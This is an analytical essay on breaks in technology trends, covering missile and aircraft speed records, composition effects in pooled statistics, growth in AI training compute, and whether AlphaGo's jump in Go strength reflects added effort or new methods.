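Predicting the date would have been harder. Grace doesn't fit a trend to rocket speeds or work out what date it would have given in, say, 1950. The most useful late evidence was secret. RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet Union/Russia*, a chronology of rocket tests, lists a February 1956 test of a shorter-range Soviet missile with a live nuclear warhead, and failed R-7 launches in May and July 1957. The views of American officers suggest what well-informed people could foresee without such evidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the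 ICBM* says that Air Force leaders of the 1940s saw the missile's potential but expected bombers to dominate for another ten years. That was a fair estimate of the date, and far better than extending the aircraft trend, which would have put such speeds centuries away. But the same leaders thought missiles would supplement aircraft rather than replace them.

A forecaster would also have had to guess which kind of missile would cross first. The Burya, a Soviet long-range cruise missile, first flew six days after the R-7's success. Cruise missiles are much slower than ballistic ones. Even BrahMos, reportedly the fastest supersonic model, reaches only about 1,867 knots. If a cruise missile that fast had crossed first, the record would have risen in two steps, the first equal to less than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Grace's claim is therefore better supported for the size of the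 total rise than for the rise happening all at once.

### Averages and totals

Many analysts fit a trend to all the systems in a dataset instead of only the record holders. The result is closer to a pooled average, which responds to a change of fields in a different way. If *s* is a field's share of the systems and *m* is its mean on the logarithmic scale, the pooled average is

*M = sum of s·m*

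and its rate of change has two parts:

*dM/dt = sum of s·(dm/dt) + sum of m·(ds/dt)*

The within-field part, *s·(dm/dt)*, is the progress that the fields make themselves. The composition part, *m·(ds/dt)*, comes from changes in their shares.

Suppose games make up 80% of a dataset, with a mean of 18, and language makes up 20%, with a mean of 21. Both means grow by 0.5 a year, and over the next year language gains 20 percentage points of share from games. The pooled average rises by 1.1, from 18.6 to 19.7, more than twice as fast as either field's mean. The within-field part of this rise is 0.5, and the composition part is 0.2 × 21 − 0.2 × 18, or 0.6. Once the shares settle, growth in the pooled average falls back to 0.5 a year, so the chart shows a slowdown although neither field slowed. If language had instead lost 20 points of share to games, the pooled average would have fallen by 0.1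 even though both fields had grown.

Demographers routinely separate these parts. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, found that world life expectancy rose by 0.261 years annually during the 1980s. Improvements within countries averaged 0.314 years, but the composition part subtracted 0.053 because populations grew faster in countries where people died younger. McMillan and Rodrik (2011), in *Globalization, Structural Change and Productivity Growth*, found a similar drag on productivity. In countries that rely heavily on natural resource exports, the movement of workers between sectors has typically reduced growth, because the resource industries are very productive but cannot absorb the surplus workers from agriculture.

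Each field's share of an AI dataset depends partly on the rules for including a model. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a model can count as notable because it had more than a million monthly users or cost more than a million dollars to develop. A field that attracts users and money can therefore make up more of the dataset without any change in its technical progress.

A total, such as the computing power that all fields use together, accelerates even if every field keeps growing at its old rate. The total's growth rate is the average of the fields' growth rates, weighted by their size, and fast-growing fields become a larger part of the total. Vaupel and Canudas Romo show that the growth rate of a total changes by the average change in the separate growth rates plus their variance, a measure of how far apart they are. Around the start of 1979, national population growth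 rates were falling by an average of 0.46 per 10,000 each year. But the variance added 0.79, so the growth rate of the world's population was still rising, by 0.33. The trend in a total changes gradually, whereas the trend in a record changes abruptly when a different field takes the lead.

### Remedies and what they hide

Statisticians face the same problem when they measure inflation. Average spending per item changes when shoppers switch to different goods, even if no price has changed. The IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025) covers the theory of how to handle this. The oldest solution is to price the same basket of goods every time.

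An analyst of AI can likewise fix each field's share at its value in a base year, which removes the composition part. In the worked example, a basket with equal shares of A and C grows by 0.8 a year without a break, but it never includes B. A fixed basket leaves out anything new, so it becomes less representative with age. For example, a basket for ocean travel fixed in 1900 would contain only ships, even though many people now fly.

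Chain-linking keeps the basket of fields up to date by letting it change from one period to the next. The analyst measures growth over each short period, using only the fields present at both its start and its end, and compounds the growth figures into a single index. A new field's growth counts after it enters, but its starting level does not affect the index.

| Series in the worked example | Growth before year 4 | Jump at year 4 | Growth from year 4 to 6.5 | Growth after year 6.5 |
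|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 0.6 a year | 1.6 | 0.2 a year | 1.0 a year |
| Average of all fields present | 0.8 a year | 0.6 | 0.6 a year | 0.6 a year |
| Fixed basket of A and C | 0.8 a year | none | 0.8 a year | 0.8 a year |
| Chain-linked index, equal shares | 0.8 a year | none | 0.6 a year | 0.6 a year |

Chain-linking removes the jump but leaves a kink, because the slow-growing B now makes up a third of the basket. It can also discard real progress. In 1919 an aircraft made the same crossing as a liner four times as fast, but a chain-linked index of crossing speeds would count none of that gain.

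A running top ten addresses a narrower problem by making the trend less sensitive to outliers. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI defines frontier models as those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The exact number of models seems to matter little, since Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in growth between the top five, ten and fifteen in a separate analysis. But the two AlphaGo programs still distort the trend. Epoch AI estimated growth after a slowdown in 2018 at 3.3-fold a year with them and 4.2-fold without them.

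Tracking the top ten instead of the record also does little to prevent a break when the leading field changes. If developers in field B released ten systems soon after year 4, those systems would fill the list, and the top ten would jump and then slow much as the record does. If they released them over several years, the break would be more gradual but harder to date and to match with a shift in attention.

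Separate series show the within-field trends directly, so they are the best place to start when explaining a break. But almost any field can be divided further. According to AI Impacts, for instance, land speed records rose by 1.8 miles an hour each year until shortly after the first jet-propelled car, and by 164 miles an hour each year after that. Separate lines for each type of engine might remove much of that break. An analyst who keeps dividing can turn nearly every break into a change of leader, but the resulting series will be too short to test. Choosing the fields before looking for breaks is therefore safer.

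For some purposes, the combined series is also the one that matters. Grace roughly estimates that the first intercontinental missiles cut the time needed to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A defence planner with one chart for aircraft and another for rockets might have seen no break in either, despite this drop in delivery time.

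## Training compute from vision to games to language

Published estimates of how fast the largest training runs grew in the 2010s range from a doubling every three or four months to one every two years or more. The analysts studied much the same history but differed over which systems to include, whether to fit one trend or two, and how to treat AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go programs that DeepMind published in October 2017.

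### The 3.4-month trend

The debate began with OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018). It covered 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of computing power for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much. From AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, training compute rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI later added older systems and found that compute had doubled about every two years between 1959 and 2012.

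OpenAI estimated compute in two ways. Where it could, it counted the operations needed to process one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming the chips ran at a third of their maximum speed. For AlexNet, the two methods give 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> and 5.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value, which is a small error on a chart that spans a factor of 300,000.

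A few estimates relied on larger guesses. The hardware details for GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, give about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. The commercial version trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it could have used 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied the figure by about 32, the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.

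OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Until 2014, most systems in its sample used one to eight graphics chips. The largest runs of 2018 used hardware that cost several million dollars, and OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years. Carey (2018) replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. If compute grew tenfold a year and chip prices stayed constant, a $5 million hardware purchase would become a $5 billion one in three years.

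In 2021 Alex Lyzhov, whose analysis Sevilla and colleagues summarise, added seven newer systems and found that the trend had not continued. Training compute had grown by less than one doubling in about three years, after roughly ten doublings in the three years before. The record grew 1.5-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, when at the old rate it would have grown nearly 600-fold.

This comparison depends heavily on its starting point. AlphaGo Zero used the most compute of any system in OpenAI's sample and came near the end of it, so it made the earlier growth look faster and the later growth look slower. If its compute was unusual for its time, both estimates are distorted.

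### A separate trend for very large models

Sevilla and colleagues tried to reconcile the two results with a dataset of 123 systems. They proposed that a second trend split off from the main one in late 2015. Training compute for models of ordinary size continued to double every 5.7 months. For a group of 16 very large models, beginning with AlphaGo, it started about a hundred times higher and doubled every 9.9 months. On this account, OpenAI's trend line was too steep because it started with ordinary models and ended with very large ones.

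They chose the large group by eye, marking the systems that looked exceptional on the chart, and then looked for a numerical rule that would reproduce the selection. Under the rule they settled on, a system's compute, on a logarithmic scale, had to be at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of it. Because they fitted the threshold to their own choices, it is not independent evidence that two groups exist.

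Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that 13 systems could reasonably go on either side of the line. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 enlarges the group from 20 systems to 32 but lengthens its doubling time only from 10.3 months to 11.6. The estimated growth rate therefore depends fairly little on where the line is drawn. But a threshold would also pick out a top group if all the systems followed a single, widely scattered trend, and Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in the distinction.

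They also removed a few systems with unusually low compute, many of them from new fields such as poker, the card game Hanabi and hide-and-seek. Removing them makes sense for estimating growth in established fields, but it also removes some of the evidence for composition effects, because small systems from new fields would pull down a combined average.

A composition effect also appears elsewhere in their results. When they fitted a single trend to the period OpenAI had studied, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. For the years after 2017 they got 4.5 months. Yet the doubling time for the whole period was 5.7 months, longer than for either part. This is possible because the first fitted line ends at 10<sup>21</sup> operations and the second begins at 5 × 10<sup>19</sup>, twenty times lower. The gap probably arose because the Go programs at the end of the first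 period pulled its line upward and the second period opened with more ordinary systems, not because developers cut their budgets.

Sevilla and colleagues also estimated growth within each field from 2009 to 2022.

| Field | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months | 5.1 to 7.4 |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 months | 4.1 to 6.2 |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 months | too wide to use |
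| Other | 19 | 6.8 months | 5.8 to 8.2 |

For games, the growth rate could be anything from zero to more than tenfold a year. The intervals for vision and language overlap, so compute for language may not have grown faster than compute for vision. If the central estimates are right, the ratio of language to vision compute rose by about 40% a year. The trend would then have bent only slightly upward when language overtook vision, rather than jumping a hundredfold as it did in 2015.

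The two Go programs also lengthen the doubling time of the record series. Sevilla and colleagues found that, without them, the record doubled every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022, about the same as the 7.2 months for 2009 to 2016. With them, the paper gives the doubling time as 8.5 months in one place and a year in another. Removing the two programs raises the number of record-setting systems from seven to nine, because four smaller systems then qualify.

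### The slowdown among the ten largest models

By 2024 Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, more than three times as many as the 2022 paper had. Across all of these models, compute grew 4.1-fold a year, and a trend with a break did not fit reliably better than a straight line. For frontier models, those among the ten largest when they came out, compute grew 6.9-fold a year up to June 2020, but a trend that slowed in about 2018 best described the whole period.

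The slowdown still appears without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. With them, a kinked line has a BIC 38 points lower than a straight line. Without them, the difference falls to 21 points, which is still large. The kinked line beat the straight one in all of Epoch AI's 1,000 resamples, with or without the two programs. The date of the slowdown is much less certain. Without the two programs, the best estimate is January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. A 2023 analysis by Lohn also found a slowdown after about 2017. It defined the frontier differently but used Epoch AI's data, so it adds no new systems.

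The estimated growth rate after the break depends on whether the fit includes the Go programs and whether it allows a jump in level as well as a change in slope.

| Growth after the 2018 break | Kink only | Kink and jump |
|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 3.3-fold a year | 4.4-fold a year |
| Without them | 4.2-fold a year | 4.8-fold a year |

Epoch AI prefers 4.2. It left out the two Go programs because they spent most of their compute simulating games to generate training data, unlike most modern systems. The lowest estimate, 3.3, is the least reliable, because a line with a jump fits the data that include those programs better by BIC, and that line gives 4.4. Much of the gap between 3.3 and 4.2 therefore comes from fitting a continuous line to data with two very high points.

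Epoch AI tentatively explains the slowdown as the end of a "compute overhang". In the early 2010s, experiments were small compared with the computing power developers could have bought. Once developers saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on small but growing clusters of graphics chips. Beyond about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to obtain.

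This resembles catch-up growth, but here all of deep learning was catching up with the available hardware. OpenAI's account of the period fits this idea: typical large runs went from a few chips before 2014 to between 10 and 100 in the next two years. Sevilla and colleagues had suggested other causes of slow growth among very large models, including budget limits, the difficulty of splitting a model across many machines, and a chip shortage. The shortage began in 2020, too late to explain a break in 2018. Budget limits and engineering difficulty are similar to Epoch AI's own explanation. But Epoch AI says it lacks the information to identify the cause and is not confident in the overhang explanation.

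### Language models catch up

Training compute grew much faster for language models than at the frontier in these years. Epoch AI found that the compute of notable language models rose 9.5-fold a year (interval 7.4 to 12.2) from June 2017 to May 2024. The period begins when Google researchers published the Transformer, the design that most language models now use.

Growth in the training compute of the ten largest language models slowed around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3. It fell to about fivefold a year, although the data are consistent with anything from 3.1 to 7.3. Epoch AI interprets the earlier, faster growth as catch-up that began as the field became popular and ended when language models reached the frontier.

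The timing supports this reading, but the similar growth rates afterwards are weaker evidence than they seem. Once language models make up most of the ten largest models across all fields, the two lists nearly coincide, so their training compute has to grow at similar rates. The slowdown appears only among the largest language models, and a straight line remained the best fit for notable language models as a whole.

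Starting in June 2017 also affects the measured growth, though Epoch AI had good reason to do so because it had only 21 earlier estimates for language models. GNMT had appeared nine months before, and Epoch AI now estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, almost 900 times as many as the original Transformer. Compute grew about 42,000-fold in the three years from the Transformer to GPT-3, but 47-fold in the slightly less than four years from GNMT to GPT-3. The catch-up was therefore mostly by research models, since at least one commercial language system had already been at the frontier.

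Extrapolating from GPT-3 gives a check on the later rate. Epoch AI started from GPT-3's 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and assumed fourfold growth a year, which gives 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the release date of GPT-4 and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for that of Google's Gemini Ultra. Fivefold growth gives 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, fall between the fourfold and fivefold projections. Someone using only data from before GPT-3 would have had to choose between the rate for all notable models, about threefold a year, and the rate at the frontier, sevenfold.

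### The break in model size

Language models also broke from their earlier trend in size, measured in parameters (the values a model learns in training). Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (2021) included 139 systems. In every field it covered, parameter counts doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until between 2016 and 2018. The doubling time for language models then fell to between four and eight months.

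*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a later study with more data, found the same contrast. Language models grew by seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2018, then by another five in four years. Their doubling time fell from three years to three months. Vision models grew more steadily.

This break occurred within language, so a change of leading field cannot explain it. It could reflect either more attention or a better method. The 2021 analysis suggested that researchers might have recognised the advantages of larger models, or that new designs such as the Transformer might have made size more useful. The Transformer appeared in the middle of the period when the trend broke and made larger compute budgets more attractive, so the dates cannot separate the two causes.

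Parameter counts are also a poor guide to effort. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each piece of text it processes, so a developer can enlarge a model without using more compute by training it on less text. Some designs use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Game-playing systems have few parameters, but some took enormous amounts of compute to train. The AlphaGo projects would barely stand out on a chart of parameter counts.

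### Two estimates for AlphaGo Zero

Epoch AI's current data put AlphaGo Zero's training compute far below what earlier analyses imply. A table published with Epoch AI's estimate of overall compute growth lists 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> for AlphaGo Master. The earlier analyses imply between 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 2.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> for AlphaGo Zero, or 200 to 300 times more. On the new figures, neither program ever held the record for training compute.

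Epoch AI seems to have made the change after April 2024, when *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) described a dataset of models above 10<sup>23</sup> operations as running from AlphaGo to Gemini. The reason for the change can only be inferred, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* has no entry about the Go programs and *Estimation*, its guide to methods, does not discuss games that a program plays against itself.

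The most likely reason is that the new figure leaves out this self-play. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Before each move, it ran its neural network repeatedly to search through many possible continuations, and it then trained on the result. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre estimates that the search took about 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per move and that training on the move took 10<sup>11</sup>, so self-play used about 540 times as much compute as training.

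If 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations covers training alone, AlphaGo Zero trained on about 6.5 billion positions. If it generated one move per position, self-play took about 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. This is within a factor of about two and a half of the older estimates, which is good agreement for this kind of calculation. Omitting self-play would therefore account for nearly all of the difference.

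Which figure is better depends on its purpose. The Joint Research Centre argues for counting self-play, because the games depended on the program's state at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model. The larger figure is also right for measuring research attention, since DeepMind paid for the games. The smaller one is more comparable with AlexNet, which learned from photographs that took no training compute to produce. The same choice now arises for language models that learn from their own attempts at a task.

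Analysts need to apply whichever definition they choose consistently, but the current table may mix definitions. It lists AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, at 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about 170 times as many as AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI prefers to count operations but otherwise estimates compute from hardware and training time. The Joint Research Centre notes that estimates from hardware typically include all computation. If Epoch AI used different methods for the two programs, part of AlphaStar's lead could come from that difference.

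### What is left of the break

With the lower figures, AlphaGo Zero was the fifth-largest system in the table at its release and AlphaGo Master was the tenth. The resulting record series follows, showing only the last system when several set records in the same month.

| Date | Record holder | Field | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | Unsupervised feature learner | Vision | 6.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
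| January 2013 | DistBelief NNLM | Language | 2.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| June 2014 | SPPNet | Vision | 3.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| September 2014 | Seq2Seq LSTM | Language | 5.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| December 2014 | SNM-skip | Language | 3.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | Games | 3.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| January 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Games | 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| September 2016 | GNMT | Language | 6.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
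| May 2018 | ResNeXt-101 | Vision | 8.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| September 2019 | Megatron-BERT | Language | 2.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| October 2019 | AlphaStar | Games | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Language | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

The lead in training compute changed fields nine times in eight years, and each field regained it at least once. This is much less orderly than the familiar sequence from vision to games to language. Fields that grow steadily never regain a lost lead, so the record in this period is better described as a series of exceptional projects.

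The jump at AlphaGo also shrinks, because the first version, AlphaGo Fan, needed only about a quarter more compute than SNM-skip, a language model from ten months earlier. Some of the older estimates are uncertain, however. For example, OpenAI put Seq2Seq at about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, an eighth of Epoch AI's figure. The measured gap between the very large models and the earlier trend therefore depends on a few estimates for 2014 and on which systems the dataset includes.

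The stall remains, but it starts a year earlier. From AlexNet to GNMT, compute rose 14,000-fold in four years, doubling every 3.5 months. This is almost exactly OpenAI's rate, so the rapid growth did not depend on AlphaGo Zero. Over the next three years, from GNMT to Megatron-BERT, the record rose only 3.3-fold, doubling about every 20 months.

GNMT is an unreliable starting point for measuring the stall, because its compute figure depends on a multiplier that OpenAI guessed. Multiplying OpenAI's inputs for the system gives 6.6 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which matches Epoch AI's figure, so Epoch AI appears to have kept the multiplier. Without it, GNMT would never have held the record, and the leader in late 2016 would have been NASv3, a Google project that trained thousands of networks to find a good design for an image classifier. Measured from NASv3, the stall becomes a slowdown, with compute doubling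 every four months from AlexNet to NASv3 and every ten months from NASv3 to Megatron-BERT.

An average over the ten largest systems depends less on any one estimate. In Epoch AI's table, the geometric mean of their training compute grew 6.5-fold a year from the end of 2013 to the end of 2017, and 4.8-fold a year over the next four years. Without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, the rates are 6.2 and 5.0. This rough calculation uses three dates, but it agrees with Epoch AI's 2024 finding that growth in frontier training compute slowed whether or not the Go programs were in the data.

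The same table gives some evidence about individual fields. Among systems that Epoch AI classes only as vision, the training compute record grew nearly sevenfold a year from July 2012 to NASv3 in November 2016, then only doubled each year on average until ViT-22B in February 2023. In language, no system passed GNMT until July 2019. If the lower figure for GNMT is correct, SNM-skip held the language record from December 2014 to August 2018, an even longer pause.

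If the estimates are right, the largest training runs in both vision and language slowed or paused at some point in the second half of the decade, which rules out a pure composition effect. A shift of attention from vision to language could explain why vision slowed, but not why language paused too. A common limit, such as the cost of large clusters, fits better and is consistent with the overhang explanation. But these comparisons use only a handful of systems, and the dates were chosen after looking at the data, so the evidence is only suggestive.

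### Growth since 2020

Since GPT-3, every record holder in Epoch AI's table has been a language model or a model that handles language along with images or sound. A change in the leading field therefore cannot explain any later change in the record's growth rate, although developers may still have moved effort between tasks within language.

As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. That is a doubling every 5.2 months. For all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI gives 4.4-fold a year in its summary and 4.7-fold in its results. These rates are close to the range of fourfold to fivefold that it recommended in 2024, and well below the more than elevenfold a year implied by a 3.4-month doubling time.

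xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest known training run in Epoch AI's 2026 figures, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The record grew 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. It covers only runs that outsiders can estimate, and they increasingly rely on indirect evidence to do so. Epoch AI based even its GPT-4 figure on second-hand reports. A future pause in the known record could therefore mean that growth has slowed, or only that developers have stopped releasing the details.

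## Jumps in performance when a neglected task gets more effort

A rating or test score can also jump within a single field, where a change in the leading field can't be the cause. The jump may instead happen because a rich newcomer spends far more on the problem than anyone had before, even if an extra dollar or researcher achieves no more than it used to. AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, both from DeepMind, are the best-known candidates for this explanation.

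### A simple model of effort

Suppose performance rises by a fixed amount each time effort doubles:

*P = a + c log<sub>2</sub> E*

Here *P* is performance, *E* is effort, *a* is a constant, and *c* is the gain per doubling. If effort normally doubles every *T* years, performance rises by *c/T* a year. A sudden *k*-fold increase in effort adds *c* log<sub>2</sub> *k*, so

*jump in years = T log<sub>2</sub> k*

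Suppose effort on a task doubles every two years until a newcomer increases it 64-fold. That is six doublings, so the record gains twelve years of progress at once, though the returns to effort have not changed. If effort then grows at its old pace, the record improves at its old rate from a higher level. If the newcomer leaves, the others need twelve years to match the record, unless they can copy what the newcomer did.

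The gain per doubling, *c*, cancels out of the formula, so the jump depends on the size of the increase and how slowly effort used to grow. A 64-fold increase equals three years of progress at the earlier rate in a field where effort doubled every six months, and thirty years where it doubled every five years. Neglected fields are especially prone to such jumps because their effort is also small enough for one company to multiply. In a crowded field, hardly anyone can afford to spend 64 times as much as the leader.

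Real data on chess come close to the example. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compiled a history of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs' computing power grew by 38% a year, and their Elo ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more points, so a 64-fold increase would be worth about 437 points, or 11.6 years of progress. The figure for Go was similar, at 246 points per tenfold increase. For protein-structure prediction, a tenfold increase was associated with 6.7 more points on a 100-point scale.

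These figures are correlations over decades in which the programs' methods also improved, so some of the gains attributed to computing power may have come from better ideas. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power. Yet they also cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on a single 1994 personal computer, years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with far more hardware.

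If ideas improve steadily regardless of budget, so that only a share *s* of past progress came from effort, the jump shrinks to *s T* log<sub>2</sub> *k*. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimated that better hardware accounted for roughly half of the progress in both chess and Go. With hardware as a proxy for effort and *s* set to one half, the 64-fold increase produces a jump equal to six years of progress instead of twelve.

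The effort explanation fails if effort did not rise, or rose far too little to produce the jump at the field's earlier rate of improvement per unit of effort. Analysts have to estimate that rate from data before the jump, since otherwise the explanation could be made to fit any jump. The explanation also fails if the new program beats the old ones on equal resources, because then something besides resources must have changed.

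The extra effort may also have led to the better method, since a larger team can try more ideas. Unlike the original claim, this explanation would not let a forecaster work out the size of the jump from the budget, because nobody knows in advance how good a method the team will find. One test of it is whether groups with less money were moving towards the same method more slowly.

### AlphaGo's playing strength

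Before AlphaGo, Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, according to Grace. A stone is a free move that a stronger player gives a weaker one, and is worth roughly one amateur rank. Grace (2020) later calculated in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner to superhuman level, a period that ended when AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in 2017.

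Few people worked on computer Go before AlphaGo. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi recalls "a handful of researchers working on the problem". The papers that describe Pachi and Fuego, then the two strongest open-source Go programs, have two and four authors respectively, while the AlphaGo paper has 20.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports a tournament between AlphaGo and the leading Go programs of the time, with about five seconds per move. It also reports ratings for versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. In the table, CPUs are ordinary processors and GPUs are graphics chips, which run neural networks much faster.

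| Program | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 1888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1929 |
| AlphaGo without its two main networks | 48 CPUs | 1457 |
| AlphaGo with the value network only | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2077 |
| AlphaGo with the policy network only | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2416 |
| AlphaGo, complete, on one machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2890 |
| AlphaGo, complete, on many machines | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3140 |

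In October 2015 the large version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil, though Fan Hui won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. No program had beaten a professional without a handicap before, and Silver and colleagues note that people had thought this was at least a decade away.

The jump from Crazy Stone, the best earlier program, to AlphaGo on one machine was roughly four to six handicap stones. AlphaGo was rated 961 points higher. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with one amateur rank, or about one stone, which makes the lead about four stones. The lead was probably somewhat larger, because AlphaGo still won 77% of its games after giving Crazy Stone four stones. The paper's ratings for Crazy Stone with and without this handicap imply about 150 points per stone, and so a lead of about six stones.

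If Go programs were improving by one stone a year, AlphaGo was four to six years ahead of trend when running on one machine and five to eight years ahead when running on many. Both figures are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump. But progress had slowed after 2011, and if the rate by 2015 was half a stone a year, AlphaGo was twice as many years ahead.

### Brundage's and Barnett's arguments

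In 2016 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued that people had exaggerated the suddenness of AlphaGo's success. The earlier trend in computer Go came from small teams with modest hardware and little data. DeepMind used far more people, hardware and data, so a forecaster should have expected AlphaGo to beat that trend. The fair comparison is with a trend adjusted for the extra resources. Brundage thought it unclear whether AlphaGo had departed from the adjusted trend, and nobody had seriously tried to model such trends.

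Brundage also questioned how surprised the experts had been. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, was among those who had suggested that victory was a decade away, but Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion. When Brundage asked the games researcher Michael Bowling in 2015, Bowling said it would take five years at most. At a meeting at about that time, game-AI specialists had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go ratings and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only a year too early. But Brundage acknowledged that the slowdown after 2011 would probably have led Yamashita to choose a later date.

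Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, accepted that AlphaGo was probably a jump in performance. Barnett's best guess was that a jump in attention caused it, because DeepMind had invested much more money in Go than any competitor. On this view, AlphaGo provides little evidence about AGI, because one developer is unlikely to outspend the rest by so much on a system with obvious economic value. One objection was that few groups were aiming at AGI at the time and DeepMind was by far the best funded of them, so a similar spending gap could have opened in AGI research.

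Grace's 2013 study shows why the adjustment matters. It had mostly output data, so it assumed that the number of people working on a problem stays roughly stable over a few years. Under that assumption, jumps in progress would tentatively point to some other cause. The assumption was reasonable for most of the history of computer Go, but it fails when a company assigns 20 people to a problem that only a handful had worked on.

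Barnett did not have spending figures, and author lists are a crude substitute, but they are evidence of a large rise in effort within Go. Still, the project was not extreme for a big technology company, since the first AlphaGo only slightly exceeded the previous record for training compute, according to Epoch AI's current figures.

### What effort could have bought

Hardware used during play explains only a small part of AlphaGo's lead. Running AlphaGo on many machines instead of one gave it 22 times as many graphics chips and 25 times as many ordinary processors, but added only 250 Elo points. Expanding the system further, from 176 graphics chips to 280, added another 28 points. Because the program stayed the same, these comparisons measure the effect of hardware better than a correlation across decades does.

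With two graphics chips, which any university could have afforded, AlphaGo's rating was 2738. With one chip it fell to 2181, only about one rank above Crazy Stone, and that result alone seems to favour Brundage. The comparison is approximate because Silver and colleagues ran this test at two seconds a move. At the rate Thompson and colleagues found, Crazy Stone would have needed about 8,000 times its computing power to match AlphaGo on one machine.

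Most of AlphaGo's lead came from its two networks. Like AlphaGo, earlier programs chose moves by exploring possible continuations, but they judged a position mainly by playing many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. AlphaGo's policy network proposed moves that a strong player might consider, so the program spent less time on bad ones. Its value network estimated who would win from a given position. Together, the networks raised AlphaGo's rating by 1,433 points on the same machine.

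The value network is the harder of the two to explain by effort. Many researchers had thought Go was too complex for a program to judge a position directly. Silver and colleagues found that a single estimate from the network was nearly as accurate as playing out games with their strong policy network, and used 15,000 times less computation. Getting the same saving from faster chips would take nearly fourteen doublings of computing power, or about 28 years at one doubling every two years.

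Even so, the value network depended on resources as well as insight. When the team first trained it on records of human games, the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so a game contains much less information than its length suggests. The team solved this by having the program play 30 million games against itself and taking one position from each. This was only practical for a group that could generate that many games.

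The policy network looks more like something that added effort would have produced anyway. Another group had recently trained a similar network on expert games that predicted 44.4% of the experts' moves, while AlphaGo's network predicted 57%. The basic design came from image recognition, and AlphaGo's networks treat the board as a 19-by-19 image. DeepMind was applying a method to Go that had already succeeded in a busier field, as one would expect when a neglected field catches up.

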